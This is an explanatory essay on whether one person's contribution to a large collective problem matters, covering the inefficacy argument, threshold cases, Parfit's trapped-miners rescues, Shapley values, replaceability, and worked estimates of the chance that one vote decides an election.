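# Does one person's contribution to a very large problem matter? Causal share, thresholds and the feeling of futility

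## What the feeling of futility claims, and the terms needed to test it

A collective impact case is one in which many people's acts together cause or prevent something important, but no single act seems to change the result. Elections, the market for meat and the burning of fossil fuels are examples. Moral philosophers have argued about such cases since at least the 1970s, largely because each person involved seems able to justify doing nothing.

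In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, the philosopher Julia Nefsky (2023) gives the example of someone who worries about climate change and has to choose between public transport and the car for today's trip to work. Climate change would do less harm if enough people left their cars at home, but it is hard to believe that doing so for this one trip would reduce the harm. If it would not, the commuter may wonder why they should take public transport.

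The thought is common enough for pollsters to ask about it. Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* (2026) surveyed 23,704 adults in 31 countries and found that an average of 52% rejected the statement that there is no point in changing our behaviour because it will make no difference to climate change. The other 48% must include people with no view either way. Because the statement refers to "our" behaviour, it also combines doubt that one commuter's change would help with doubt that even everyone's changing would. Asked separately whether it is too late to do anything about climate change, 25% agreed and 48% disagreed. That is a different belief, since a person can think there is plenty of time left and still think their own bus ride is pointless.

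The commuter's reasoning is an example of the inefficacy argument, which in general form has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An outcome gives me a reason to act only if my act would make a difference to that outcome.
2. In this case my act would make no difference: the outcome will be the same whether or not I act.
3. Therefore the outcome gives me no reason to act.

An act makes a difference, in the sense used here, if the outcome would have been different had the person not done it and everything else stayed the same. Acting usually also has a downside, if only a slower journey, so the argument that it makes no difference implies that not acting is better, rather than just as good. Mark Budolfson makes this point in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) with the example of someone buying a factory-farmed chicken. If the purchase has no effect on how many chickens suffer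 and the buyer enjoys the meal, then the purchase does some good and no harm, even if the chickens' suffering matters far more than anyone's dinner.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Premise 1 needs an amendment anyway. Nikhil Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, mentions a gun with several chambers, only one of them loaded. Pulling the trigger while it points at somebody will probably hurt nobody, but the chance that it will is still an excellent reason not to. So the premise should read "would or might make a difference", and premise 2 then becomes harder to defend, since it must now rule out any chance worth counting. Most of the argument over voting and shopping is about whether it can. Nefsky denies even the amended premise 1, because she thinks an act can help to bring about a result without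 making the difference. Others accept the conclusion and look for reasons to act that have nothing to do with the outcome, such as fairness or solidarity.

### Three ways for a part to be tiny

People who feel futile tend to say that their part is tiny, which can mean at least three things. It can mean a small fraction of the whole problem, as when a gift puts one poor child through school but leaves global poverty almost unchanged. It can mean a small probability of changing the outcome. One vote will almost certainly not decide a national election, but if it did, it would decide the whole election. Or it can mean a small effect on each person affected. Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 essay, gives the example of an electric heater left on during a power shortage, which might keep the whole community in the dark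 for one hundredth of a second longer.

These need different answers. The school fees determine whether a child gets an education, so the reply is to look at the child rather than the total. There is no probability to estimate, and the effect is easy to notice. For the vote, one has to estimate the chance that it changes the result and multiply that by what is at stake, and the product may be large or negligible. For the heater, one must settle whether a hundredth of a second of darkness is a harm at all before multiplying. If it is, a million people suffer it and the total may be considerable, but otherwise the total is zero.

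The line between small chances and small effects is a familiar one in this literature. The blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports that a survey article of hers separates an extremely small chance of making a difference from a chance of making only a very small one. Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, draws a similar line between cases with a trigger, where most acts do nothing and some act does a great deal, and cases where every act shifts some underlying quantity by too little for anyone to perceive. He thinks that weighing chances deals with the first sort quite easily. In a pure case of the second sort there is no chance that a given act makes a difference that matters morally, so the same calculation has nothing to work on, and he concedes that a more complicated reply is necessary. (Whether effects that nobody can feel may count is the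 subject of the case about a pint of water.)

One act can be tiny in more than one of these ways. The commuter's car trip produces a minute fraction of the world's emissions, it may have a small chance of triggering a particular harm, and any other effects are spread over billions of people. A reply that answers one worry can therefore leave another unanswered, which is perhaps why people so often find the standard reassurances unconvincing.

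An act can also be futile even if its effects are large. Venkatesh retells Bernard Williams's story of George, a scientist who disapproves of chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, another scientist will take it. George's work might have large effects, but his taking the job changes nothing if the other scientist would do equivalent work. This is replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing had I not done it. Calculations about small chances don't remove this kind of futility, because the outcome is the same whether or not I act.

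### Ten volunteers and one threshold

An invented example helps separate four quantities that are easy to confuse in these discussions. A food bank asks ten people to help on Saturday. If five or fewer come, it stays shut. If six or more come, it opens and serves 60 meals, no matter how many extra helpers there are. Six is the threshold, the number of contributions at which the outcome changes all at once.

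Suppose that eight people come, including Ana. The average effect is the total effect of all the acts divided by their number, here 60 ÷ 8 = 7.5 meals. The marginal effect is what one more act adds to what the others already do. Ana's is zero, because the other seven would have opened the doors without her. If exactly six come, the average effect rises to 10 meals, but Ana's marginal effect is 60, since without her nobody eats. She is pivotal, meaning that her contribution takes the total across the threshold. So is each of the other five, whatever order they arrived in. It is a little odd that six people each made a difference of 60 meals when there were only 60 meals in total. Crediting each of them with ten, as the share-of-the-total view does, would remove the oddity, but that view has its own problems, as a case about trapped miners will show.

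On Friday evening Ana does not know how many will come, but she can estimate her expected impact, which is the value of each possible effect of her act multiplied by its probability, then added up. Her coming adds 60 meals if exactly five of the other nine come, and none otherwise. Her expected impact is therefore 60 meals times the chance that exactly five others come, and that chance depends on what she knows about them. In the rows below that give each person's odds, the nine decide independently.

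| What Ana believes about the other nine | Chance that exactly five come | Her expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| Each is as likely to come as not | 24.6% | 14.8 meals |
| Every number from zero to nine is equally likely | 10% | 6 meals |
| Each is 90% likely to come | 0.74% | 0.45 meals |
| All nine are certain to come | 0% | 0 meals |

Only in the second row does Ana's expected impact equal the average effect of ten people's coming, 60 ÷ 10 = 6 meals. That row also matches a popular shortcut. In Kagan's simplest case, n people act and one of them triggers the result. He gives each person a 1/n chance of having been the one, so each act's expected effect is 1/n of the total. Budolfson objects that 1/n is right only for somebody with no further evidence about how far the total is from the threshold, and that people usually have some. The third row supports his objection. If nine people come,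 the average effect is about 6.7 meals, but Ana, who had good reason to expect a crowd, could expect to add less than half a meal.

In his own examples the extra evidence lowers the figure, but it can also raise it. In the first row, Ana has reason to think the count will be close, and her expected impact of 14.8 meals is well above the ten she would get from an equal split among six. So one person's expected impact can be higher or lower than the average effect. Where there is no threshold, the quantities can also be equal. If each helper cooked six meals regardless of who else turned up, the average, marginal and expected figures would all be six.

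### The size of what remains

None of these four quantities measures how much of the problem remains afterwards. Suppose a rescuer can save one of 100 people who would otherwise die, so that 99 die instead of 100. Now suppose 1,000,000 people would otherwise die and the rescuer can again save one, so that 999,999 die instead of 1,000,000. The rescue falls from 1% of the problem to 0.0001%, but it saves one life in both cases.

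Glover makes the same point about the moral worth of an act, which he says does not depend on the people one cannot help. He suspects that large problems paralyse the imagination, so that an achievement anyone would think important by itself looks like nothing beside the total. Course notes from Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) describe the mistake as a slide from one claim to another. "My gift will make no significant difference to the famine" is usually true, but "My gift will make no significant difference to anyone" is often false. Venkatesh finds a related error in the thought that the problem will still exist whatever I do. Climate change will occur whatever the commuter does, but an act may affect how severe it is.

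Lives saved one at a time add up, so the distance still to go does not reduce the value of each one. But when the good arrives only at a threshold, the distance to that threshold matters a great deal, because it affects the chance of being pivotal. Suppose the food bank needs six volunteers to open, and Ana knows that only one other will come. The food bank will stay shut and her Saturday will produce no meals, so she would be right to think the trip useless as a way of feeding people. It would be useless because the food bank is four volunteers short, whether the town has a hundred hungry people or a million.

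### Who has to answer the argument

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. Critics usually appeal to values outside the theory. For example, they object that killing one healthy patient to save five others with the organs would be right under the theory. A consequentialist can simply reply that the critic cares about something other than consequences.

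The inefficacy argument is harder to dismiss. Kagan begins with a factory owner who releases poison into a stream, killing a village girl who drinks from it. Consequentialism can easily explain why this is wrong, since she would have lived had he not released the poison. Kagan then imagines thousands of factories releasing toxins through tall smokestacks. The wind scatters the toxins so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory, but many people still fall ill. Apparently, one molecule more or less harms nobody, so if an act is wrong only when it makes a difference, no owner acts wrongly. Yet the pollution is wrong only because of its results. Kagan admits that consequentialism therefore appears to fail "by its own lights", though he goes on to argue that this appearance is misleading.

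This problem also affects people who aren't consequentialists. A deontologist holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results, because they violate a right, for instance, but on most such views an act's effect on other people's welfare is still one reason for or against it. Budolfson points out that if the effect is nil, deontologists lose that reason too. They can naturally fall back on the objection that the buyer of the chicken is complicit because the purchase supports a cruel business. In a companion paper, *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, Budolfson replies that if the effect of one purchase is lost in a long supply chain before it can change how many birds the farm raises, it should also be lost before it reaches the farm's profits. People with no moral theory face much the same difficulty. Venkatesh notes that most of us believe both that we ought to join collective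 efforts to improve things and that it matters a great deal whether what we do makes a difference. He attributes some of the paralysis over problems like climate change to the tension between those two beliefs.

The feeling of futility is sometimes correct. The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) imagines that everyone else is determined to bring about a collective harm and will succeed whatever one person does. Refusing to join in would achieve nothing. The post concludes that a moral theory is not mistaken if it excuses that person from a useless gesture, and that the others are to blame for the harm.

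At other times the feeling is plainly mistaken, as Budolfson says at the start of his paper, though he thinks the inefficacy argument is stronger than most consequentialists allow. One act of charity cannot solve the world's problems, but it may save someone's life. Someone who joins a group assault violates the victim's rights, even if the victim ends up no worse off than the others would have left them. Budolfson is much less sure that the feeling is mistaken when it concerns voting or buying goods that others have produced in objectionable ways. In these cases no right seems to be at stake, and one person's choice appears not to affect anyone else's welfare, even though what everyone does together matters enormously.

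## The trapped miners: does each rescuer get an equal share of the result?

On the share-of-the-total view, each contributor's impact is the group's whole result divided by the number of contributors. If a food bank needs six volunteers to open and exactly six come, each is credited with a sixth of the meals. When millions of people work on a problem, each person's share is tiny, which can make any one effort look futile. The rule can also credit a large share to someone who added nothing. The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes two rescues in which a person who followed the rule would let others die needlessly.

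Parfit tells both stories about himself, but here a rescuer named Ruth takes his place. In the first, rising water has trapped a hundred miners in a shaft. The weight of four people on a platform would be enough to raise a lift and bring all the miners up. Five people are free to go, but one of them, Ruth, could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people on her own. If she does, the other four will still save the miners.

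Suppose all five go to the platform. On the share-of-the-total view, each of them saves 100 ÷ 5 = 20 lives. Twenty is more than ten, so on this view Ruth should be on the platform. But then only 100 people survive, whereas 110 would have survived if she had gone to the other ten. Ten more people die if Ruth follows this view, because it credits her with saving miners whom the others would have saved without her.

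One could try to repair the rule by subtracting from Ruth's share whatever she takes away from the others' shares. Without her, the four would have saved 25 each. Her arrival cuts each of those shares to 20, a total loss of 4 × 5 = 20, which cancels her own 20. Her share is then zero, so under this rule she should save the ten.

Parfit then changes the case so that the repaired rule fails. This time there is no spare rescuer, and a hundred people will die unless Ruth and three others all take part. Ruth could instead save fifty people by herself elsewhere. Her share of the joint rescue is 25, so even the repaired rule tells her to leave, and then fifty people live instead of a hundred. To give the right answer, the rule must also credit Ruth with what she adds to the others' shares, which is 3 × 25 = 75. That brings her total to 100, but each of the other three also gets 100 by the same calculation,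 so the rule no longer divides up the result. Parfit says more simply that Ruth should do whatever saves the most lives in total.

The comparisons that matter are 110 with 100 in the first rescue and 100 with 50 in the second. Chappell (2021) says in *Parfit's Ethics* that dividing any of these figures by the size of the group adds no moral insight. A blog post, *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), points out another odd consequence of the share-of-the-total view. If $100 pays for the delivery of a medicine that saves someone's life, the view implies that the payment does twice as much good when a robot makes the delivery, because a human courier would get half the credit.

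### Parfit's five mistakes

Parfit thinks the share-of-the-total view is one of five common mistakes in "moral mathematics":

1. Treating each person's impact as a share of what the group achieves.
2. Assuming that if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, the only effects that count are those of that particular act.
3. Ignoring a very small chance even when it concerns a great many people, or when people take it a great many times.
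4. Ignoring very small effects on very large numbers of people.
5. Ignoring effects on very large numbers of people because nobody could perceive them.

The national election case covers small chances, and the pint of water case covers small or imperceptible effects. This section covers the mistake about particular acts, because anyone who stops dividing the result into shares and compares totals instead soon encounters it.

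### When each act alone changes nothing

Suppose X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. The death is overdetermined, meaning more than one act was enough to cause it. If X had not fired, the victim would still have died, so X's shot made no difference to the death, and neither did Y's. Anyone who judges each act only by its own effects must conclude that neither X nor Y did wrong.

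Parfit finds this absurd. He proposes that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Likewise, an act that benefits nobody may be what a person ought to do, because it is one of a set that together benefit people.

Parfit limits the set to the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In his example, X tricks someone into drinking a poison that will kill painfully within minutes, and before it takes effect Y kills the victim painlessly. The victim would still have died if only one of them had held back, but not if both had, so the group consists of X and Y, and both act wrongly. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire is not part of the group because preventing the death did not require him to act differently.

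In another version, Y can save a third person's life only by doing something that also kills the victim at once, and Y does it because the victim is about to die anyway. If X had not used the poison, Y would not have acted and the victim would have lived. X is now a group of one, and Y has done the right thing. Chappell explains that the principle's verdict depends on whether Y would have killed the victim regardless of the poison.

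The principle is harder to apply to the miners. Suppose that five people stand on the platform and the lift needs four. No one of the five made a difference, but together they saved a hundred lives. There is no single smallest group whose absence would have made the rescue fail, because any two of the five would form such a group, and there are ten such pairs. Parfit deals with this by adding that nobody has a moral reason to join a group they believe is already large enough. A latecomer who can see four people on the platform may therefore go home, but one who cannot see the platform may have a good reason to run there, even if she turns out to be the fifth.

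Frank Jackson and Ben Eggleston disagreed about whether consequentialists should accept the set-of-acts principle. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, reports their arguments and adds a proposal of his own. Jackson's main objection is that if Y, one of the two shooters, is going to fire anyway, X's decision settles only who does the killing, which consequentialists are not supposed to care about. Eggleston replies that who does the killing may matter to how we judge people's conduct, even if it doesn't affect how good the outcome is. His example is someone who can either kill one person or let somebody else kill two. By consequentialist standards, they act better if they kill the one. Petersson is unconvinced, and he seems to be right. Killing the one is better on that view because fewer people die, so the example doesn't show that who does the killing ever matters.

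Jackson also argues that Parfit cannot treat Y differently in the two poisonings, since Y's act benefits someone in both, by sparing the victim a painful death in the first and saving a third person in the second. Petersson answers that in the first poisoning the victim's lost minutes and the spared pain leave no net benefit. This reading is strained because Parfit writes that the spared pain outweighs the lost minutes. Eggleston's better answer is that Y's act depends on X's only in the second poisoning. Jackson also worries that the wrongness of a shot might depend on which bullet reached the heart first. It doesn't, because Parfit's test considers only what would have happened if the shooters had acted differently.

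Parfit says that Ruth's part in a rescue doesn't count if the others would have managed without her, but that X's part in a killing counts even though Y would have managed alone. Eggleston thinks this is inconsistent, because mere participation should matter in both cases or in neither. Petersson thinks Parfit can avoid the charge. X's shot starts a process that will kill the victim unless something else does so first, and Petersson calls this the act's causal tendency. The shot can be wrong because of that tendency, which is a fact about what it does to the victim and doesn't depend on whether X acts with others. The same idea explains why a Newfoundland trawler crew might share the blame for the collapse of the cod stock, even if the cod would have vanished just as fast without them, while a fisherman who never fished for cod would not.

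Petersson says he has not shown that Parfit is right, and he leaves open how to weigh a tendency against an act's ordinary effects. The answer matters in the miners case because a fifth person's weight on the platform also tends to raise the lift. If that tendency counted for much, Ruth would have a reason to stay there while ten people died elsewhere. So if good tendencies count at all, they must count for far less than saving lives.

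The principle is clearest when several people could all use the same excuse. *When is inefficacy objectionable* describes an "each/we dilemma", in which each person acts rightly according to a theory, but the group should have avoided the result. X and Y face this dilemma if both are consequentialists and each knows that the other will fire. Jackson doubts that real gunmen could be so sure of each other. Petersson agrees that we would normally dismiss such an excuse as false, but he is less willing to dismiss it from a trawler crew.

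### The Shapley value

After Parfit's argument, Sempere (2019) proposed a more careful way to divide credit in *Shapley values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. They commonly measure someone's impact by comparing the world as it is with the world without that person, which they call counterfactual impact. Sempere wants to replace this measure with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory. A person's Shapley value is the average amount they add when they join the group, taken over every possible order in which its members could join one at a time.

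In one of Sempere's examples, an organisation has a post to fill and two equally good applicants, A and B, who would otherwise be idle. Whoever fills the post does 100 units of good. The organisation and the applicants can do nothing without each other, and a second applicant adds nothing. The three parties can arrive in six different orders.

| Order of arrival | Organisation adds | A adds | B adds |
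|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Organisation, B, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A, organisation, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, organisation, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, organisation | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, organisation | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The counterfactual figures are 100 for the organisation and zero for each applicant. With n applicants, the organisation adds nothing only when it arrives first, which happens in one order out of every n + 1. Its Shapley value is therefore 100 × n/(n + 1), or 87.5 with seven applicants. (Sempere gives 85.7 for seven, which is the figure for six.)

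Shapley values always add up to the group's total, and people in identical positions get identical values. Counterfactual figures also treat people in identical positions alike, but they often don't add up to the total. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and if either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero but a Shapley value of one half. Likewise, the two shooters each get half a death under Shapley values and none under counterfactual figures.

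Sempere also thinks people would make better decisions if they tried to maximise their Shapley values. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each to give away. Project P costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, while Q and R cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If both donors give to P, all 15 units depend on each gift, because P needs both. If one funds Q and the other funds R, only 10 units depend on each gift, but the total is 20. Someone who maximises their counterfactual impact will therefore favour P. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for P and 10 for Q or R, so someone who maximises their Shapley value will favour the plan that does more good.

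But the example works only while both choices are open. If Bob has already sent his $1,000 to P and cannot get it back, Alice must choose between completing P for 15 units and funding Q for 10. She should complete P, although her Shapley value would be 7.5. A defender of Shapley values can treat Bob's gift as fixed, which leaves Alice as the only party, and Sempere notes that with one party the Shapley value equals the counterfactual figure. This gives the right answer, but only because Alice has first worked out which choices are still open, and after that she can just compare totals. While both choices are open, she and Bob can compare 20 with 15 without dividing either total between them. Parfit treats such coordination problems as another reason to look at sets of acts. On his view, a person who has done the best thing given what others are doing may still have failed, if they could have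 persuaded the group to do something better.

Sempere ends by asking whether there is any case in which Shapley values are clearly nonsensical and counterfactual impact gets things right. Parfit's first rescue, published 35 years earlier, looks like one. If all five people go to the platform, their positions are identical, so each has a Shapley value of 20. If Ruth leaves, hers is ten. Joining therefore scores higher by the method Sempere uses for Alice and Bob, but if she joins, the ten people she could have saved elsewhere die. In the second rescue, she scores 25 for staying and 50 for leaving, so the method favors leaving, and fifty fewer people are saved.

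Shapley values also depend on how one counts the parties. In another of Sempere's invented examples, an Indian state vaccinates 30% of its ten million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that raise the figure to 35%. If the government counts as one party, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000, at $2.20 each. The reminders lead to half a million extra vaccinations either way. As Sempere points out, the charity looks more cost-effective than the government in both versions. But a comparison with another charity could easily depend on how many agencies each works with.

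Shapley values are perhaps a way to divide credit rather than to decide what to do. The philosopher Leif Wenar has asked whether a donor whose money buys bed nets deserves all the credit for saving a boy from malaria, when other people developed the nets and the boy's mother chose to use one. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* treats this as a return to the mistaken share-of-the-total view. A reader comments that Wenar was talking about credit, a fixed quantity to be divided fairly, and that this is different from a rule for making decisions. This distinction seems correct. It would be fair for the four people in the second rescue to split a prize equally, but if one of them were deciding whether to leave halfway through, a hundred lives would depend on that decision.

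Dividing credit does guard against double counting. Suppose that saving a life takes four organisations, each of which spends $5,000. Each can correctly say that the life would not have been saved without its $5,000. But a funder would need $20,000 to save another life by paying for all four contributions. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Shapley values* recommends the method for this reason.

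### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Each of the two applicants scores zero on the counterfactual measure because the other would have taken the job. In his 1975 essay, Glover separates the excuse that someone else would do it anyway from excuses that appeal to the insignificance of a single act. He thinks most of us are reluctant to take it very seriously, but that it is very hard to refute, especially for people who judge decisions by the difference they make. The case also differs from that of the two shooters, who both act, because the second applicant takes the job only if the first does not.

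Sometimes "someone else will do it" is a good excuse. Parfit imagines that he can save either J's life or K's arm. If he doesn't save J, somebody else certainly will, but only he can save K's arm. He should save the arm, even though a life is worth far more. For the same reason, Ruth should go to the ten people in the first rescue.

It depends heavily on the word "certainly". Suppose the fifth rescuer is only 80% likely to turn up if Ruth leaves. By joining the other three she saves the hundred miners for sure. By leaving she saves ten people and gives the miners an 80% chance, for an expected total of 10 + 80 = 90. She should now stay. The two options are level when the chance is 90%, so a replacement who is merely likely to come may not be enough. (How replaceable AI safety researchers are is an empirical question, and a later case goes through the estimates.)

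What the replacement would otherwise have been doing also matters. If the fifth rescuer is certain to come, but must abandon thirty people he could have saved elsewhere, then 110 people are saved in all if Ruth leaves and 130 if she stays. A replacement may also do the job better or worse. Venkatesh notes that George, the scientist offered work on chemical weapons, cannot be sure that a rival would accept the post if he refused. That counts in favour of refusing, but a rival who did accept might pursue more dangerous research than George would, and the two possibilities could cancel out.

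If they do, George is fully replaceable, and Venkatesh calls his act pre-empted. Parfit's smallest group does not fit the case well, because the rival has not yet done anything.

Venkatesh thinks something similar may be true of much of what people emit. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, firms buy permits to emit carbon dioxide. If one household buys fewer carbon-intensive goods, its suppliers need fewer permits, and other firms can buy those permits and emit that carbon dioxide instead. (Some environmentalists buy permits and retire them for this reason.) He does not think the offset is complete, because many emissions need no permit and some fossil fuel may stay in the ground. He concludes only that cutting one's own emissions by a tonne probably cuts the world's by less than a tonne.

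Even when the excuse is true, it may not settle what someone should do. Rendall (2015), in *Carbon leakage and the argument from no difference*, accepts for the sake of argument that the industrialised countries' emissions leave the victims of climate change no worse off than they would otherwise have been. He argues that those countries still gain unjustly at the victims' expense and owe them compensation, ideally through vigorous action on the climate. A refusal can also have effects beyond the job itself. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, says that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". George's refusal might make it easier for the next scientist to refuse. If so, it does make a difference, and one would have to estimate how much.

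Competition can keep a whole industry in George's position. Venkatesh takes an example from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who studied the global clothing trade. A manufacturer that paid its workers properly would lose orders to a harsher rival, and a multinational that paid its manufacturers more would risk losing customers to its own rivals. Each firm can say with some truth that the workers would be no better off if it behaved well. Venkatesh suspects that the solution, like Young's, will have to be political and collective. A minimum standard for every manufacturer, for instance, would stop the harsher rival from undercutting the others.

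## One vote in a national election: how the chance of deciding it is worked out

Ana could work out her chance of being pivotal at the food bank by considering what nine other people might do. A voter has the same problem with millions of other people. The outcome changes when a candidate passes half the votes, and nobody knows beforehand how close the count will be. Counting past cases doesn't give the chance directly, because a large election decided by a single vote is, as Venkatesh says, unheard of, so the usual method starts from a forecast.

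### From a forecast to a chance

Suppose that Ana is deciding whether to vote for Lee, who is standing against Marsh, and that N other people will vote. Her vote is decisive if it breaks a tie, so she needs the chance that exactly half of the others choose Lee. (If N is odd, she needs the chance that Lee is one vote behind, which is practically the same.)

A forecast of Lee's share is a curve spread over many possible results, and the height of the curve at any point is the probability density there. Multiplying the density by the width of a narrow band gives the chance that the share falls inside that band. If the density at one half is 20, for instance, Lee has a 20 × 0.001 = 2% chance of getting between 49.95% and 50.05%. Now narrow the band until it contains only one possible result. With N voters the possible shares are 1/N apart, so if f is the density at one half,

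chance of a tie ≈ f × 1/N = f/N.

A bigger electorate makes this chance smaller, but it also means that more people live with the result. If Lee's victory would be worth b dollars to each of N people, the total at stake is N × b, and the expected benefit of Ana's vote is

f/N × N × b = f × b.

N cancels out because having a hundred times as many voters makes Ana's chance of deciding the election a hundredth as large and the stakes a hundred times as large.

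This works only if Ana cares about everyone's benefit. If she counts only her own b, the expected benefit of her vote falls along with her chance of deciding the election. Barnett (2020) accepts in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* that a wholly self-interested person would hardly ever have reason to vote. The total benefit must also grow with the electorate. If a referendum decides whether to build a bridge worth $10 million in total however many people vote, each vote has a smaller expected benefit in a larger electorate.

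Barnett also corrects for ties. If a coin toss settles a tie, Lee already had half a chance of winning before Ana broke it, so her vote adds only the other half. Her vote also adds half a chance if it brings Lee level from one vote behind. The expected benefit of voting is therefore f × b/2. Persuading one of Marsh's supporters to vote for Lee would be worth the full f × b, since it moves the margin by two votes. The correction is small compared with most people's uncertainty about f and b, so the next examples leave it out.

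### A close race and a landslide

Forecasters often assume that the possible results follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its standard deviation measures how uncertain the forecast is, and about two-thirds of the time the result is within one standard deviation of the expected share. If s is the standard deviation and z is the distance from the expected share to one half, measured in standard deviations, then

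f = e^(−z²/2) ÷ (s × √(2π)).

In an election with a million voters and a benefit of $100 each, suppose Lee's expected vote share is 51%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Then 50% is half a standard deviation below that, so z = 0.5 and f = 0.882 ÷ 0.0501 = 17.6. Ana's chance of being decisive is 17.6 in a million, or about 1 in 57,000. With $100 million at stake, her vote's expected benefit is $1,760. If she counted only her own $100, it would be less than a fifth of a cent.

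| Lee's expected share | Standard deviation | Density at one half | Chance of being decisive | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2 points | 17.6 | 1 in 57,000 | $1,760 |
| 55% | 2 points | 0.88 | 1 in 1.1 million | $88 |
| 60% | 2 points | 0.00007 | 7 in 100 billion | 0.7 cents |
| 60% | 5 points | 1.1 | 1 in 930,000 | $108 |

In the third row, one half is five standard deviations from the expected share, and the vote is worth less than a cent. Adding more voters would not raise its value, because f × b would be just as small with a hundred million. Large stakes make up for a small chance only when the result is in real doubt. A big expected lead doesn't always remove that doubt. In the last row Lee again expects 60%, but the forecast is so unreliable that Ana's vote is worth more than it would be with an expected share of 55% and a more reliable forecast.

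Real forecasts of close elections give similar densities. The blog post *A 10% swing in win probability corresponds approximately to a 0.4% swing* (2024), written just before the 2024 American presidential election, explains that a shift of 0.4 percentage points in a candidate's vote share changes the chance of winning by roughly 10 percentage points. Dividing 0.10 by 0.004 gives a density of 25. If one nationwide count of 150 million votes had decided that election, one voter's chance of deciding it would have been about 1 in 6 million.

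### Estimates for American presidential elections

Electoral votes, rather than a nationwide count, decide who becomes US president. Each state nearly always gives all of its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there, and a candidate needs 270 to win. A single voter therefore decides the election only if their state is tied and its electoral votes determine who wins. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimates the chance of this using state forecasts from a week before the 2008 election. It multiplies the probability that a candidate would need the state to win by the probability of a tie there if so. The result was about 1 in 60 million for the average voter and about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a vote was most likely to matter. The Honolulu Advertiser gave more exact figures of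 1 in 6.1 million for New Mexico and 1 in 7.9 million for Virginia, and quoted Gelman comparing voting to buying a lottery ticket.

The election forecaster Kremp repeated the calculation for 2016. To estimate the first probability, he counted the simulated elections in which a state had enough electoral votes to close the gap left by all the others. For the second, he used only those simulations to estimate the density of the state's result at a margin of zero. Some of his figures appear below. The last column is based on the assumption that the better president is worth $500 to each of 300 million people, or $150 billion in total. Barnett suggests $500 because the federal government raises about $10,000 per citizen each year, and spending it 5% more efficiently would be worth that much.

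| State, 2016 | Chance that its electoral votes are critical | Chance of a tie there if so | Chance that one vote decides the election | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 4% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1 million | $150,000 |
| Pennsylvania | 17% | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 2 million | $75,000 |
| Ohio | 7% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 million | $7,500 |
| California | 61% | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 7 billion | $21 |
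| Oklahoma | 3% | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 30 billion | $5 |

California's electoral votes were far more likely to be critical than New Hampshire's, but almost nobody thought the vote in California could be close, so a vote in New Hampshire was several thousand times as likely to decide the election. The dollar figures are only as reliable as the guess of $500. If the candidates differ by a tenth as much, the figures should all be divided by ten, and the expected benefit of a vote would still be thousands of dollars in the most competitive states but 50 cents in Oklahoma.

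*The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* (Neyman, 2024) used a different method, based on Nate Silver's forecast about two months before the vote. Kamala Harris won 47.7% of the simulated elections, and 49.6% with one extra point of margin in Pennsylvania, which was about 68,000 votes. Those votes raised her chance of winning by about two percentage points, so each added about 1 in 3.4 million. A vote in Pennsylvania was worth 8.2 times as much as the average American vote, which puts the average at about 1 in 28 million. Neyman put a vote in a typical swing state at 1 in 6 million.

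Neyman was answering people who thought that each swing-state vote had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the election, because fewer than 100,000 votes had decided several recent ones. In 2020, for example, Donald Trump would have won with 42,918 more votes spread correctly over Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin. Neyman thought there was only a 20–25% chance of another result that close. Campaigners also don't know beforehand where votes will be needed. Someone following a good forecast in August 2016 might have gone to New Mexico, Nevada and New Hampshire, when the states that mattered were Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. In 2024 the forecasters at 538 gave Pennsylvania the best chance of being the tipping point. But according to Good Morning America's *The 2024 election could come down to a single tipping-point state*, only slightly more than one in eight of all scenarios turned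 on one decisive state, and Pennsylvania was that state in about 17% of those.

The estimate also depends on when someone makes it. A commenter on Neyman's post had calculated 1 in 874,000 for Pennsylvania in the last week of the campaign, and Neyman replied that he too had got about 1 in a million by then. The race in Pennsylvania was still even and there was less time for that to change, so the forecast of the vote share had narrowed around one half, which made a tie more likely.

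### Is one in sixty million as good as zero?

Ignoring a chance of 1 in 60 million because it feels like no chance is the third of the five mistakes in moral mathematics that Parfit lists. Barnett quotes Parfit's example of nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. If each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and there are a hundred reactors with a thousand such components each, the engineers should expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

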